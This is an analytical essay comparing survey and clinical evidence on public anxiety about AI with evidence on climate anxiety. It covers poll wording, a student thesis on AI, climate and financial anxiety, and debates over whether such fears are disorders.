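Many of the polls that news outlets report as evidence of AI anxiety contain no questions about emotion, and people can judge a technology harmful without feeling anxious about it. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey for Bentley University, 39 percent of American adults said that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025 but close to the 40 percent recorded in 2023. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share reached a new high of 47 percent, up from 36 percent in 2025 and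 27 percent in 2024.

Small differences in the answer options also change poll results a great deal. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's own daily lives, and 55 percent said it would. Its respondents had to pick a side or decline to answer, while Gallup's could also choose equal amounts of harm and good, as 52 percent did. That middle option must account for part of the gap between Gallup's 39 percent and Quinnipiac's 55 percent.

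A third probability survey suggests that expectations about AI were fairly stable during 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds with largely the same respondents. In February and March, 42 percent expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, and in June and July 39 percent did, a difference that could be due to chance. But opposition to new data centers in respondents' own area rose from 49 to 61 percent over the same period.

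Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country's jobs than about its effect on their own. Seventy-one percent told Pew Research Center in 2026 that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, and Gallup's figure for the next ten years was 79 percent. Yet only 30 percent of employed people in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 10 percent were very concerned. In the Annenberg survey, leaving out respondents who were not working, about 41 percent were worried about losing a job or having hours cut, and about one in seven was very worried. These personal questions are probably a better guide to how many people are distressed about AI than predictions about the national economy are.

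### Loss of control and extinction

Polls offer much less evidence on the largest fear. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. The most common concerns were job loss (64 percent), people becoming unable to think for themselves (56 percent) and misinformation (52 percent). More people worried about criminals, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Only the top three harms worried a majority, and each of the 20 worried at least a quarter of respondents, so the share for "going rogue" must lie between 25 and 50 percent.

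These figures are less firm than they look. Anthropic counted everyone who chose "somewhat worried", the second point on the scale, or higher as worried. YouGov drew the 52,000 respondents from its online panel, and the published margin of error of 0.6 points accounts for chance but not for any difference between panel members and other Americans, which a large sample doesn't remove.

Polls that ask directly about loss of control find more concern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) put concern about such scenarios at around 60 percent in various polls, with no clear sign of growth. They also cite research in which both experts and the public considered catastrophic outcomes unlikely. These findings are compatible because someone may think a takeover improbable and still say it concerns them when a pollster raises it. Given a list of 20 harms, the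 same person may select scams and job losses but not a takeover.

Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that fewer people were concerned about risks to human civilization than about misinformation, jobs and privacy. But when the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*.

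None of these pollsters asked people how afraid they are of human extinction. The closest questions were about AI "going rogue" or taking control, and a person can fear a takeover that leaves everybody alive. Although these polls show roughly how many people would call loss of control a concern, they give almost no idea of how many live with a fear of extinction.

### Ten thousand young people and climate change

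The best-known figures on climate emotions come from *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks, Pihkala, Clayton and colleagues, 2021). The researchers surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 between May 18 and June 7, 2021, a thousand each in Australia, Brazil, Finland, France, India, Nigeria, the Philippines, Portugal, the UK and the United States. The respondents belonged to online panels run or supplied through Kantar. Before starting, they knew the survey's length but not its topic, which should have kept it from attracting mainly people who cared about the climate.

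Fifty-nine percent of respondents were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 84 percent were at least moderately worried. The researchers also asked whether climate change made respondents feel each of 14 emotions, letting them answer "yes", "no" or "prefer not to say". Sixty-seven percent said it made them afraid, and the same share said it made them sad. Sixty-two percent felt anxious, 57 percent felt angry, 56 percent felt powerless and 42 percent felt grief, while 31 percent felt optimistic. Three-quarters thought the future was frightening, 56 percent thought humanity was doomed, and 39 percent were hesitant to have children.

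More than 45 percent said their feelings about climate change negatively affected their daily lives. Journalists and researchers often repeat this figure, but it is an average across very different countries.

| Country | Very or extremely worried | Anxious | Daily life negatively affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46% | 58% | 26% |
| United Kingdom | 49% | 60% | 28% |
| Nigeria | 51% | 66% | 66% |
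| India | 68% | 64% | 74% |
| Philippines | 84% | 83% | 74% |
| All ten countries | 59% | 62% | 45% |

The last row weights every country equally, so a different choice of ten countries would have produced different overall figures. The high figures for the Philippines are plausible in a country repeatedly hit by typhoons and floods. Nigeria's figures are more puzzling, because more young people there reported effects on their daily lives than reported being very worried. Some may have been thinking of the effects of heat or floods rather than the effects of their feelings about them. Translation may also have affected the answers. The two Portuguese-speaking countries had the lowest shares reporting grief, 23 percent in Portugal and 29 percent in Brazil.

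Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote their own questions because no suitable standard ones existed, did not measure mental health, and could not determine how severe the distress was. Yes-or-no questions can encourage people to say yes, but respondents agreed with the negative emotions much more often than with the positive ones, so they were not agreeing with everything. The campaign group Avaaz paid for the survey and arranged for Kantar to collect the data, but had no part in the analysis. The study is good evidence that worry about climate change was widespread among young people with internet access in 2021, but much weaker evidence that nearly half of them were impaired.

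Newer surveys also find that worry about climate change is common, but they support more cautious conclusions about distress. *Hope and Fear* cites a 2023 survey of young American adults in which 85 percent were worried about climate change and 38 percent said their feelings about it affected daily activities such as focusing on school. In 2021, 26 percent of young Americans reported such effects, but the two surveys differ too much to establish a rise. *Emotional Needs in the Face of Climate Change* reports on a nationally representative sample of 1,006 young Dutch adults, whose median score was 25 for general anxiety and 11 for climate anxiety. For the typical young adult in the Netherlands, climate change is a modest source of anxiety compared with everything else.

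Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats* (2025), which covers adults in 25 countries, found that concern about climate change as a threat had declined. False information, the global economy and terrorism stood out as major threats.

### When AI and climate appear on the same list

A few pollsters have asked the same people about both AI and climate change, but they asked how important each issue is, not how people feel about it. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public over AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, who works there, and his colleagues report that respondents judged war, climate change, mental health and unemployment to be more important problems than AI. According to a reader's comment on the forum post *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert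 views of AI*, AI came last on the list.

The Seismic Foundation drew a more hopeful conclusion for its own cause, stressing in its press release *On the Razor's Edge* that people expected AI to make almost everything they care about worse. This can be true even if people rank AI low among their concerns. Someone who ranks unemployment near the top and AI at the bottom may be thinking of AI when they think about unemployment.

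AI no longer ranks low everywhere. In an American poll described in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues, but it had risen more than any other over the past year and had overtaken climate change, guns and abortion. In the Public First survey, just over a third of respondents placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. GZERO Media says AI has joined inflation, war and climate change among the world's worries in that survey, but does not say it has overtaken them.

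So by 2026 the Seismic ranking was out of date for the United States and uncertain for Europe. Britain's official statistics agency, ONS (2026), lets people name as many important issues as they like. In June 2026, 53 percent of adults in Great Britain named climate change and the environment, and 54 percent named employment, up from 41 percent a year earlier and 31 percent in 2024. Some of that increase may reflect worry about AI, since 57 percent in the King's College London survey expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, but a weak labor market would have the same effect. This makes it hard to tell how worry about AI compares with worry about climate.

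AI can overtake climate change on such a list because people care more about AI or because they care less about the climate, and there is evidence of both.

### Age, sex, income and party

Young adults differ from older adults more in what they expect from AI than in how worried they are about it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 35 percent of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) were very concerned, compared with 39 percent of both millennials and baby boomers, differences well within the margin of error for groups of that size. But 81 percent of Generation Z expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66 percent of baby boomers. The Annenberg researchers found a similar gap, with 47 percent of adults under 30 and 30 percent of those over 65 expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country. Worry among young adults may still be rising, as Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues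 to climb* (2026) indicates. In the UK, 43 percent of university students thought AI was good for humanity, compared with 24 percent of the general public, yet students were also the most likely to expect job losses fast enough to cause civil unrest.

Women are more worried about AI than men in nearly every survey that compares them. In a Quinnipiac poll, 44 percent of American women and 32 percent of American men said they were very concerned. In the UK, 18 percent of women agreed that AI was positive for humanity and 44 percent disagreed, while men were more evenly divided.

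The share of Americans who were very concerned about AI was 39 or 40 percent in every income group up to $200,000 a year, but 31 percent above that. The richest group was also more likely than the poorest to be very excited (16 percent against 4). Trippenbach and colleagues likewise found more concern among women and people on lower incomes, and suggest that better-off people see AI as part of a system that works for them. In Anthropic's survey, however, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about AI taking jobs than people who had not gone beyond high school, presumably because AI already does more of the tasks that graduates are paid for.

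From 2021 on, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI, but by June 2025 the two parties were level, at 50 and 51 percent, according to Pew figures reprinted in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). By March 2026 Democrats were more intensely concerned, with 49 percent telling Quinnipiac they were very concerned, compared with 28 percent of Republicans. Including those who were somewhat concerned, the figures were 89 and 78 percent. Rutgers researchers found that confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell among Democrats from 56 percent in late 2024 to 44 percent in the summer of 2026, while it rose among Republicans from 45 to 56 percent. Americans have been divided along party lines over climate change for decades, and they may be becoming divided over AI too, though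 from a much more even start.

Worry about AI rises with self-reported knowledge of it but falls with use. Half of the Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. In Anthropic's survey, 54 percent of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of people who never used it. People's ratings of their own knowledge may not reflect what they actually know. In the Rutgers survey, 82 percent of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, but on average they judged only 49 percent of twelve statements about it correctly.

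Comparing these patterns with climate is difficult because Hickman and colleagues present their results by country, not by income or party, and surveyed only young people. Even so, their survey found the most worry about climate change in poorer countries, while Public First found the most pessimism about AI in rich ones, led by the United States and Canada. Nigerians were the most optimistic about AI's effect on society, but optimism does not rule out fear. In GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), 40 percent of Generation Z in both India and the United States regarded the dangers of AI as very serious, compared with 39 percent in South Africa, 34 percent in Kenya and only about 13 percent in China.

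### Why "very concerned" is not a measure of distress

A retired teacher who thinks Congress should regulate AI might tell a pollster that she is very concerned, because she considers the matter serious and wants that on record. She might then not think about AI again for a month. Her answer would be honest, but it would express a judgment about what deserves attention. The pollster would not have asked how often she thinks about AI, whether she sleeps badly or whether she has trouble working.

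Telling a pollster that you are very worried about an issue doesn't show that you have an anxiety problem. In May 2025, for example, 54 percent of Americans said they were very worried about government corruption, according to George Mason University's *Top Public Worries in the U.S.*

Climate researchers have asked about both milder and stronger feelings, and the milder ones are more common. In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, young people gave "concerned" an average rating of 2.22 and "worried" 1.81, but "scared" only 1.29 and "depressed" 1.20. Ninety-one percent agreed that they were worried about the effects of climate change, while their average distress score was in the middle of the range. In the ten-country survey, the correlation between worry and effects on daily life was just 0.22, or about 5 percent shared variance, so a young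 person's level of worry was a poor predictor of whether it disrupted their life.

No pollster has published an equivalent comparison for AI, but polls suggest that much of the concern is compatible with ordinary life. Forty-eight percent of Americans who use AI daily told the Rutgers researchers that they were worried about it, nearly the same as the 50 percent among all adults. In the UK, 43 percent expected to use AI in future and 41 percent were afraid of it.

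Comparisons between worry about AI and worry about climate change also depend on which answers are counted. In one survey, 59 percent of young people were very or extremely worried about climate change, and in another, 38 percent of American adults were very concerned about AI, a gap of 21 percentage points. If milder answers are included, the gap shrinks to 4 points, with 84 percent at least moderately worried about climate change and 80 percent at least somewhat concerned about AI.

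Restricting the comparison to young Americans helps only a little. Forty-six percent of them were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 35 percent of Generation Z were very concerned about AI. Any of several differences between the surveys could explain this eleven-point gap. The climate survey offered two answers above "moderately" and Quinnipiac's only one above "somewhat", so an equally worried person had more ways to be counted in the climate survey's top group. Hickman's respondents had volunteered for an online panel and answered on a screen in 2021. Quinnipiac's answered an interviewer by telephone in 2026, and people tend to admit less distress to an interviewer than on a screen.

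A pollster could remove most of these differences by randomly splitting one probability sample and asking half about AI and half about climate change, with identical wording. Questions about lost sleep and trouble working would also distinguish the retired teacher from someone who needs help.

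## Studies that measured both anxieties in the same people

Asking the same people about both threats avoids many of the problems of comparing separate polls. Aleena Tahir surveyed 586 Canadian students for her 2025 master's thesis in counseling psychology at the University of Lethbridge in Alberta, *The Effects of Generation Anxiety on Post-Secondary Mental Health Outcomes*. They completed the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, the AI Anxiety Scale, a seven-item scale of financial anxiety, and a questionnaire on recent symptoms of depression, anxiety and stress. Tahir knew of no peer-reviewed research on these three anxieties and the mental health of her generation. No later study appears to have given both a climate anxiety scale and an AI anxiety scale to the same people.

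### Anxiety about AI, climate and money in 586 students

The students were born between 1997 and 2006. Some were recruited through a Lethbridge system that gives psychology students a bonus mark for taking part in research, and others through posts on sites such as Reddit and Facebook. Sixty-eight percent were women and 55 percent were white. The posts named all three anxieties, so they may have attracted students who already had strong feelings about them. More than a third reported a diagnosis of depression or anxiety within the past two years.

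The average AI score was 63, close to the 58 of Maya, the hypothetical student who expects human extinction. The average climate score was 18, close to her brother's 19.

Students who scored higher on any of the three anxiety scales tended to have more symptoms. The upper half of the table shows these correlations, and the lower half shows standardized regression coefficients, which estimate each anxiety's association with symptoms after adjusting for the other predictors.

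| Measure | Depression | Anxiety | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation with symptoms** | | | |
| AI anxiety | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Climate anxiety | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Financial anxiety | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| **Standardized coefficient** | | | |
| AI anxiety | dropped out | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Climate anxiety | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Financial anxiety | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Loneliness | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

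A standardized coefficient compares two people who differ by one standard deviation on one predictor and are alike on the others. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average.) Suppose two students are equally lonely and equally worried about money and the climate, but one scores 63 on the AI scale and the other about 85. With a coefficient of 0.09, the second student is predicted to score 0.09 standard deviations higher on anxiety symptoms, which is less than one point on a questionnaire where the average was 14. For stress, the coefficient of 0.13 amounts to 1.2 points, while an equally large difference in financial anxiety goes with 2.9 points.

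Based on calculations from the published statistics, AI anxiety on its own accounts for about 0.6 percent of the differences between students in anxiety symptoms and 1.3 percent of the differences in stress. Financial anxiety and loneliness each account for about 7 percent of the differences in stress. Tahir also found that the links between the anxieties and the symptoms were no stronger among students who were lonelier, knew more about the threats or relied more on social media for information.

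Even the small figures for AI may be too high. Tahir used stepwise regression, in which software keeps whichever predictors improve its predictions. A weak predictor can be selected by chance, and the usual significance tests don't account for this. The link with stress is probably too strong to be due to chance, but the link with anxiety symptoms was the weakest that the software kept.

The thesis overstates some of its results. It says that the three anxieties together explained about a third of the differences in mental health, but those models also included loneliness and, for depression, social support and employment. It also says that loneliness explained 38 percent of the differences in depression, but the whole model explained only 37 percent. The 38 percent figure is a Cohen's f² of 0.38, an effect size that corresponds to about 28 percent.

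### Why money and loneliness mattered more

Financial anxiety is more closely linked to stress symptoms than AI anxiety is, partly because of what the questionnaires cover. The items on the financial anxiety scale come from the diagnostic criteria for generalized anxiety disorder, so they cover whether money worries make people irritable, tense, tired or unable to sleep. The stress questionnaire also covers irritability and trouble relaxing. The AI scale covers various fears but not sleep or concentration, so its scores are less likely to match the symptoms.

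This doesn't explain the result for loneliness, because that scale consists of three plain questions about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. It seems more likely that loneliness and money matter more because students deal with them every day. When Tahir asked students which of the three stressors contributed most to their generation's depression and anxiety, 448 of 539 answers mentioned money, 74 climate change and 38 AI. One student wrote that Generation Z could "pass down AI worries to the next generation" but could not pay for basic necessities or find work. Only 20 answers mentioned isolation, but the question did not offer it as a choice.

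*Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (Ogunbode, Player and colleagues, 2025) found a similar ranking but did not measure AI anxiety. The researchers surveyed 461 students at three English universities in the winter of 2021–22 and 400 other young adults across the UK in March 2022. They used the same questionnaires for climate anxiety, financial anxiety and loneliness, and added health anxiety and worry about COVID-19. They also recruited more carefully, advertising the survey as a study of anxiety and mental health and revealing the interest in climate only at the end. Women made up 87 percent of the students and half of the second sample.

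On its own, climate anxiety was associated with poorer mental health, with correlations of 0.19 among the students and 0.27 in the other sample. The link was no longer significant in either group once the researchers included the other stressors. Averaged over every possible combination of predictors, loneliness added 21 percentage points to the explained variation in mental health among the students and 23 in the other sample, while climate anxiety added about one in each. Financial anxiety was the strongest predictor of insomnia, and climate anxiety still had a small link to insomnia only among the students.

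Climate anxiety therefore held up better in Canada than in Britain, possibly because Ogunbode and colleagues included health anxiety, which may partly reflect a general proneness to worry. If so, Tahir's small coefficients for AI might have shrunk further had she measured health anxiety too. But averages can hide a more distressed minority. Fewer than 8 percent of the British participants had moderate or severe climate anxiety, and Ogunbode and colleagues acknowledge that climate change could be the main source of distress for this group. AI could likewise be the main source of distress for a few of the students in Lethbridge.

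### What the students wrote

Tahir also asked the students to write down what concerned them most about climate change and about AI. About 530 answered each question. She labeled the concerns in their answers, grouped the labels into categories and counted how many students' answers fell into each category. Many answers fell into more than one. The table shows the eight most common categories for each threat.

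| Concern about AI | Mentions | Concern about climate change | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 176 | Extreme weather | 110 |
| Unethical use, such as deepfakes and scams | 108 | Future generations | 102 |
| Dependence and loss of human skills | 106 | Inaction by governments and companies | 62 |
| Loss of control or takeover | 62 | Loss of wildlife | 60 |
| Art and creativity | 48 | Irreversible damage | 58 |
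| Telling real from fake | 44 | Loss of food, water and other resources | 50 |
| Misinformation | 39 | Being unable to effect change | 48 |
| Fast growth and lack of regulation | 34 | Denial | 42 |

Jobs were the most common concern about AI, appearing in a third of the answers. About one answer in eight mentioned loss of control or takeover, although the students had not been given a list of concerns. Only 21 answers, or 4 percent, were about trouble learning to use AI, which has the most weight in the AI Anxiety Scale. A questionnaire based on the students' own answers might have had stronger or weaker links with distress.

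In their answers about climate change, 48 students wrote about being unable to effect change. One objected that people are told to change their behavior but have "no ability to fix the climate crisis". Tahir found no category of personal powerlessness in the answers about AI. The closest category was loss of control, but those students feared that humanity would lose control of machines, not that they themselves had no say.

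The contrast is weak evidence that students feel less powerless about AI. Tahir asked what concerned them, not whether they felt able to do anything about it, and she formed the categories separately for each threat. She doesn't mention a second, independent coder. She could have coded a student's helplessness about AI companies as concern about regulation, inequality or loss of control. Some students did express a fear of losing control over their own futures when they wrote about AI in their answers about their generation's mental health.

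The survey itself may also have prompted students to think about their personal influence on climate change. The version of the climate scale that Tahir used has extra items on recycling, turning off lights and guilt about wasting energy, and it ends with "I believe I can do something to help address the problem of climate change". The AI scale has no similar items. If the open questions came last, as in her description of the survey, students answered them after being asked about their influence on the climate but not on AI.

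The counts show that frustration over inaction is common in what these students say about climate change. A fairer comparison with AI sets the 62 mentions of inaction by governments and companies against the 34 mentions of AI's fast growth and lack of regulation, and that difference is smaller. To compare powerlessness, researchers would have to ask about it directly. *Suspicious of AI?* includes the question "because of AI, do you feel powerless?", which would work equally well for climate change.

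### Do the two anxieties share a cause?

Tahir acknowledges that a generally anxious student may give high ratings on every scale. If that fully explained why people who worry about AI also worry about the climate, the two anxieties would have little connection beyond occurring in the same people.

Tahir's data could help settle the matter, but the thesis doesn't report the correlation between climate anxiety and AI anxiety, and readers can't work it out from the published figures. The correlations of each with anxiety symptoms, taken alone, are compatible with any value from about −0.8 to almost 1. If general anxiety were all that the two had in common, they should correlate at the product of their separate correlations with it, 0.34 × 0.30, or about 0.10. A correlation of 0.4 would mean that they share something else. She told participants that she planned to deposit the anonymous data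 in a repository, so another researcher may be able to check.

Ogunbode and colleagues published all the correlations needed to do the same calculation for climate anxiety and financial anxiety in Britain. If symptoms of anxiety and depression were the only link between the two, they would correlate at 0.08 among the students and 0.15 in the other sample. The actual correlations were 0.37 and 0.36, much higher than current distress can explain. Some of the excess must come from the questionnaires, since both anxiety scales include items on lost sleep and poor concentration. The rest could reflect a lasting disposition to worry, which the symptom measure would mostly miss because it has only four items and covers only the past two weeks.

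Evidence on that disposition is mixed even for climate anxiety. In *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community*, a study of Chilean scholars, climate anxiety and generalized anxiety correlated at 0.47. *Developing and evaluating a situated psychometric instrument for assessing climate anxiety* reports a correlation of only 0.26 between a new climate anxiety measure and the symptom questionnaire that Tahir used. *Measuring young individuals’ responses to climate change*, which validated two climate scales in Slovenia, reports that some earlier studies found practically no relationship.

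The results seem to depend on which kind of anxiety researchers measure. *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* treats the stress part of that questionnaire as a measure of chronic worry about many subjects, and the anxiety part as closer to a measure of panic and other specific fears. When the analysis included both, young people with more chronic worry were more distressed about the climate, while those with more specific anxiety were slightly less distressed. The Australian researchers suggest that climate distress may belong to a wider set of worries about the state of the world. Tahir's results for AI anxiety fit this pattern, because it correlated most strongly with stress and its largest coefficient was also for stress.

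For AI, only one small study has tested the role of a general disposition. *Student Wellbeing and Labor Market Disruption* surveyed 70 college students about AI anxiety, their symptoms and their intolerance of uncertainty, a tendency to find not knowing what will happen hard to bear. Students with more AI anxiety had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, but this link was no longer significant in the fuller model, as would be expected if intolerance of uncertainty contributed to both. But with 70 people, a correlation must reach about 0.24 to be significant, so the study would probably not have detected a remaining link as small as the ones in Lethbridge.

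Tahir's regressions include a rough check of their own, because they take account of whether students had a recent diagnosis of depression or anxiety. AI anxiety still predicted stress, so the link is not just a matter of diagnosed students also being afraid of AI. (According to the thesis, students with a diagnosis had fewer anxiety symptoms, which Tahir attributes to treatment and resilience. A simpler explanation is that the software stored "yes" as 1 and "no" as 2, which would reverse the meaning.)

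The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis predicts instead that the two anxieties will compete, because people can only worry so much and a new threat crowds out an old one. Ogunbode and colleagues cite studies in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts, though they call the evidence mixed. Their own positive correlations don't refute the hypothesis, because a person who worries more than her neighbor about both AI and the climate may still think less about the climate in the week she loses her job to software. Researchers would need to question the same people several times to test this. Tahir questioned participants only once, as did Ogunbode and colleagues. For the same reason, neither study can establish whether the anxieties cause distress or distress makes people more anxious about the world.

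The two fears may also share a source in the belief that the world will end soon. About one in three Americans expects it to end within their lifetime, according to research published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* and described by Petrova (2026) in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. Billet, one of the researchers, told the German broadcaster DW that these people see climate change, pandemics and AI as more severe risks than other people do, fear them more and want costly action to stop them. This is the closest thing to evidence of a shared source beyond general worry, though people may also come to expect the end because AI or climate change already frightens them.

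People who hold such a belief may respond to it differently. *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, an account from the psychology department at the University of British Columbia, where Billet did the research, contrasts people who think humans are bringing about the end of the world through climate change with people who think it follows a divine plan. Both groups might score high on fear, but the second has less reason to think a change of policy would help.

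## What clinicians report, and whether the anxiety should be treated

Surveys mostly reach people who are coping with their worries, while therapists and doctors hear from people who have asked for help. By October 2026, newspapers were reporting that more and more of the people seeking help wanted to talk about AI.

### What patients say

Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told The New York Times that discussing fears about AI had become a regular part of her workday. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" and that clients outside the technology industry shared these fears. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) quotes her and Mark Wilkes, a therapist who calls the feeling "techistential dread" and likens it to vertigo, because people can't tell whether the next advance will help or threaten them.

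Other clinicians hear more about purpose than about catastrophe. Elaine Ryan, a psychologist in Ireland, said that former clients and readers kept asking "Where do I fit now?", according to Futurism's *AI Anxiety*. She thinks AI stirs up older fears of not being good enough. In MindSite News' *What Was I Made For?* (2026), a therapist describes people who still have their jobs but feel less necessary as software takes over one task after another. They may become irritable or feel like impostors, even when they are doing well. Psychiatric Times (2026) argues that a universal basic income would not replace the structured day or the absorption in a task that people get from work.

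Mary Alvord, a psychologist near Washington, D.C., told Scientific American in 2023 for *‘AI Anxiety’ Is on the Rise* that clients of all ages were already bringing up AI. Their worries ranged from online privacy to humans becoming obsolete. Edgington and Nelson (2026), in *AI and Existential Dread*, call existential dread about AI a rising concern in pediatric psychology. Polls such as the King's College London survey offer firmer evidence of parents' fears for their children than clinicians' reports do.

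Blashki, a general practitioner in Australia, describes a milder case. His patient was half-smiling and showed no sign of clinical anxiety, only a persistent unease about a world that other people were redesigning without asking. Blashki says that most people don't worry about an AI apocalypse every day, but that the fear surfaces when there are news stories about AI systems behaving unpredictably. He was writing in February 2026, about eight months before Thompson's remarks appeared, so the contrast may reflect timing as much as the difference between a doctor's office and a therapy practice in Silicon Valley.

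None of these accounts can show how common the problem is. A therapist who sees 25 clients a week, five a day, would hear about AI every working day if one client each day talked about it, even though four-fifths of her clients never raised it. Those who did might have come for another reason, such as a divorce. People in therapy also differ from people who never seek it, and reporters writing about AI anxiety will call the therapists who see it. Some therapists share the fear, which may make them quicker to notice it. A practitioner writing in *The impact of AI on people at work*, from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), admits that therapists bring AI into the room themselves while "keeping one eye on our own roles".

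Polls by therapy companies have a different weakness, which is that a company selling treatment benefits when ordinary worry looks like a condition. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026), an article written for the therapy company Thriveworks and published on a Seattle television station's website, reports that one in four Americans is anxious about AI. It links to Thriveworks' page on existential dread. The figure is plausible, since 38 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they were very concerned, but a pollster with nothing to sell is a better source.

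### A stress response or a new disorder

In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review of the literature, the psychiatrist So Hye Jo of Yeungnam University in South Korea defines AI anxiety as fear, anxiety and stress that arise when people lack either sufficient understanding of AI's effects and development or sufficient control over them (Jo, 2026). A person who knows little about AI can meet this definition, but so can an expert who can't influence what companies build.

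Jo distinguishes AI anxiety from technostress, the strain of using computers and other information technology. Technostress comes from having too much to process, from work that intrudes on private life and from software that keeps changing. AI anxiety comes from features of AI itself, such as its unpredictability and its ability to make decisions without a human. The Mental Health Commission of Canada, in *AI – A Fresh New Anxiety*, instead calls AI anxiety the latest form of technostress. Each description fits some people. Technostress describes Maya's uncle well, but it doesn't cover Maya's fear of extinction.

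Jo then divides AI anxiety into five kinds. The last column of the table shows how well Wang and Wang's AI Anxiety Scale covers each.

| Kind of anxiety | What the patient fears | Coverage on the AI Anxiety Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and adaptation | Failing to keep up | Eight items on learning |
| Occupation and role | Losing a job, and with it identity and standing | Six items on replacement and dependence |
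| Distrust and loss of control | Surveillance, bias, decisions that nobody can explain | Four items on misuse, malfunction and robot autonomy, none on surveillance or bias |
| Identity and the human–machine boundary | Machines that seem conscious or human | Three items on humanlike robots |
| Existential and catastrophic | Threats to human survival and to future society | No item on extinction |

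Jo presents this scale as the representative tool for measuring AI anxiety, but a clinician who relied on it would miss the fifth kind. Jo's suggested interview questions are better suited to finding it. One asks patients what concerns them most about a future driven by AI.

Jo sees AI anxiety as a response to stress, not a disorder in its own right, and says it can trigger or worsen anxiety, depression and obsessive-compulsive symptoms. The evidence for this is thin. The review cites a survey of 217 Romanian adults in which AI-related technostress accounted for about 12 percent of the differences in anxiety and just under 10 percent of those in depressive symptoms. Jo acknowledges that the survey used a general measure of technostress and cannot establish cause and effect.

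*Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)* (2025) goes further and proposes a new clinical construct for the distress of people who have lost work to AI or expect to. Having a name for this distress could prompt clinicians to ask about work when a patient complains of insomnia or low mood, so that they don't miss the fear behind it. But clinicians can ask about work without a new label, and they can already treat insomnia and depression. The word "dysfunction" also implies that the problem lies in the worker, when part of the remedy may lie with the employer. Jo recommends retraining and changes to the job for patients whose work is under threat, because individual therapy may not be enough.

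### The dispute over climate anxiety

Climate psychologists have argued for longer about whether this kind of fear is an illness. Many, including Pihkala, hold that anxiety can be a healthy response to a real threat, much as Cunsolo and Ellis say of grief. On this view, a therapist who tries to remove the anxiety is removing a useful warning. Others point to people whose anxiety keeps them from sleeping, studying or working. The two sides are often describing different people. Alvord similarly says of anxiety about AI that a certain amount motivates people, but too much paralyzes them.

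*Climate anxiety and generalized anxiety are distinct, new research shows* (Dolan, 2024) describes a year-long study of 204 people in northern Spain, aged 44 to 70. Marc Williams, a clinical psychologist at Cardiff University, and his colleagues tested whether climate anxiety is just a form of generalized anxiety by checking whether the two rise and fall together. Every two weeks, participants used a phone app to rate their climate anxiety from 0 to 10 and answer two questions about general anxiety. They also reported on their sleep, diet, exercise and drinking. People who were more anxious about the climate were not more anxious in general, and a participant's general anxiety did not rise when their climate anxiety did. General anxiety was associated with poor sleep and a less healthy diet, but climate anxiety was not. Participants drank more during periods of higher climate anxiety, though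 this result did not hold up in every analysis.

Other researchers have found a link, as in the study of Chilean scholars. Williams suspects that their questionnaires produced it by counting trouble with daily life as part of climate anxiety, whereas he asked only how anxious people felt, in a single question. Gago raised a similar suspicion about the Climate Change Anxiety Scale. But one question is a crude measure, participants with an average age of 55 are a poor guide to the young, and a sample of only 204 people could have missed a weak link. Williams's study is still good evidence that someone can be very anxious about the climate without having an anxiety disorder, though a minority may still be disabled by the fear. The small study of intolerance of uncertainty among college students can't show whether the same is true of anxiety about AI.

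The name of a feeling can also affect how seriously other people take it. Thea Gregersen of the Norwegian research center NORCE and her colleagues showed 2,040 Norwegian adults a short text about young people. The text randomly varied in whether it said these young people had "climate anxiety", were "worried about climate change" or were "concerned about the climate issue". Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that politicians should consider young people's distress when designing climate policy. Average agreement was 5.46 for worry, 5.38 for concern and 4.62 for climate anxiety (Dolan, 2024, *Public perceives "climate anxiety" more negatively than "worry" or "concern"*).

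When the researchers asked what the term brought to mind, 27 percent of participants described something irrational or excessive, and only 6 percent something justified. The wording probably put off other people too, because those 27 percent could account for the overall effect only if each had lowered their rating by about three points. The reaction was especially strong among younger participants and people who were very worried about the climate, perhaps because they found the term belittling. Even so, average support stayed above the midpoint of 4.

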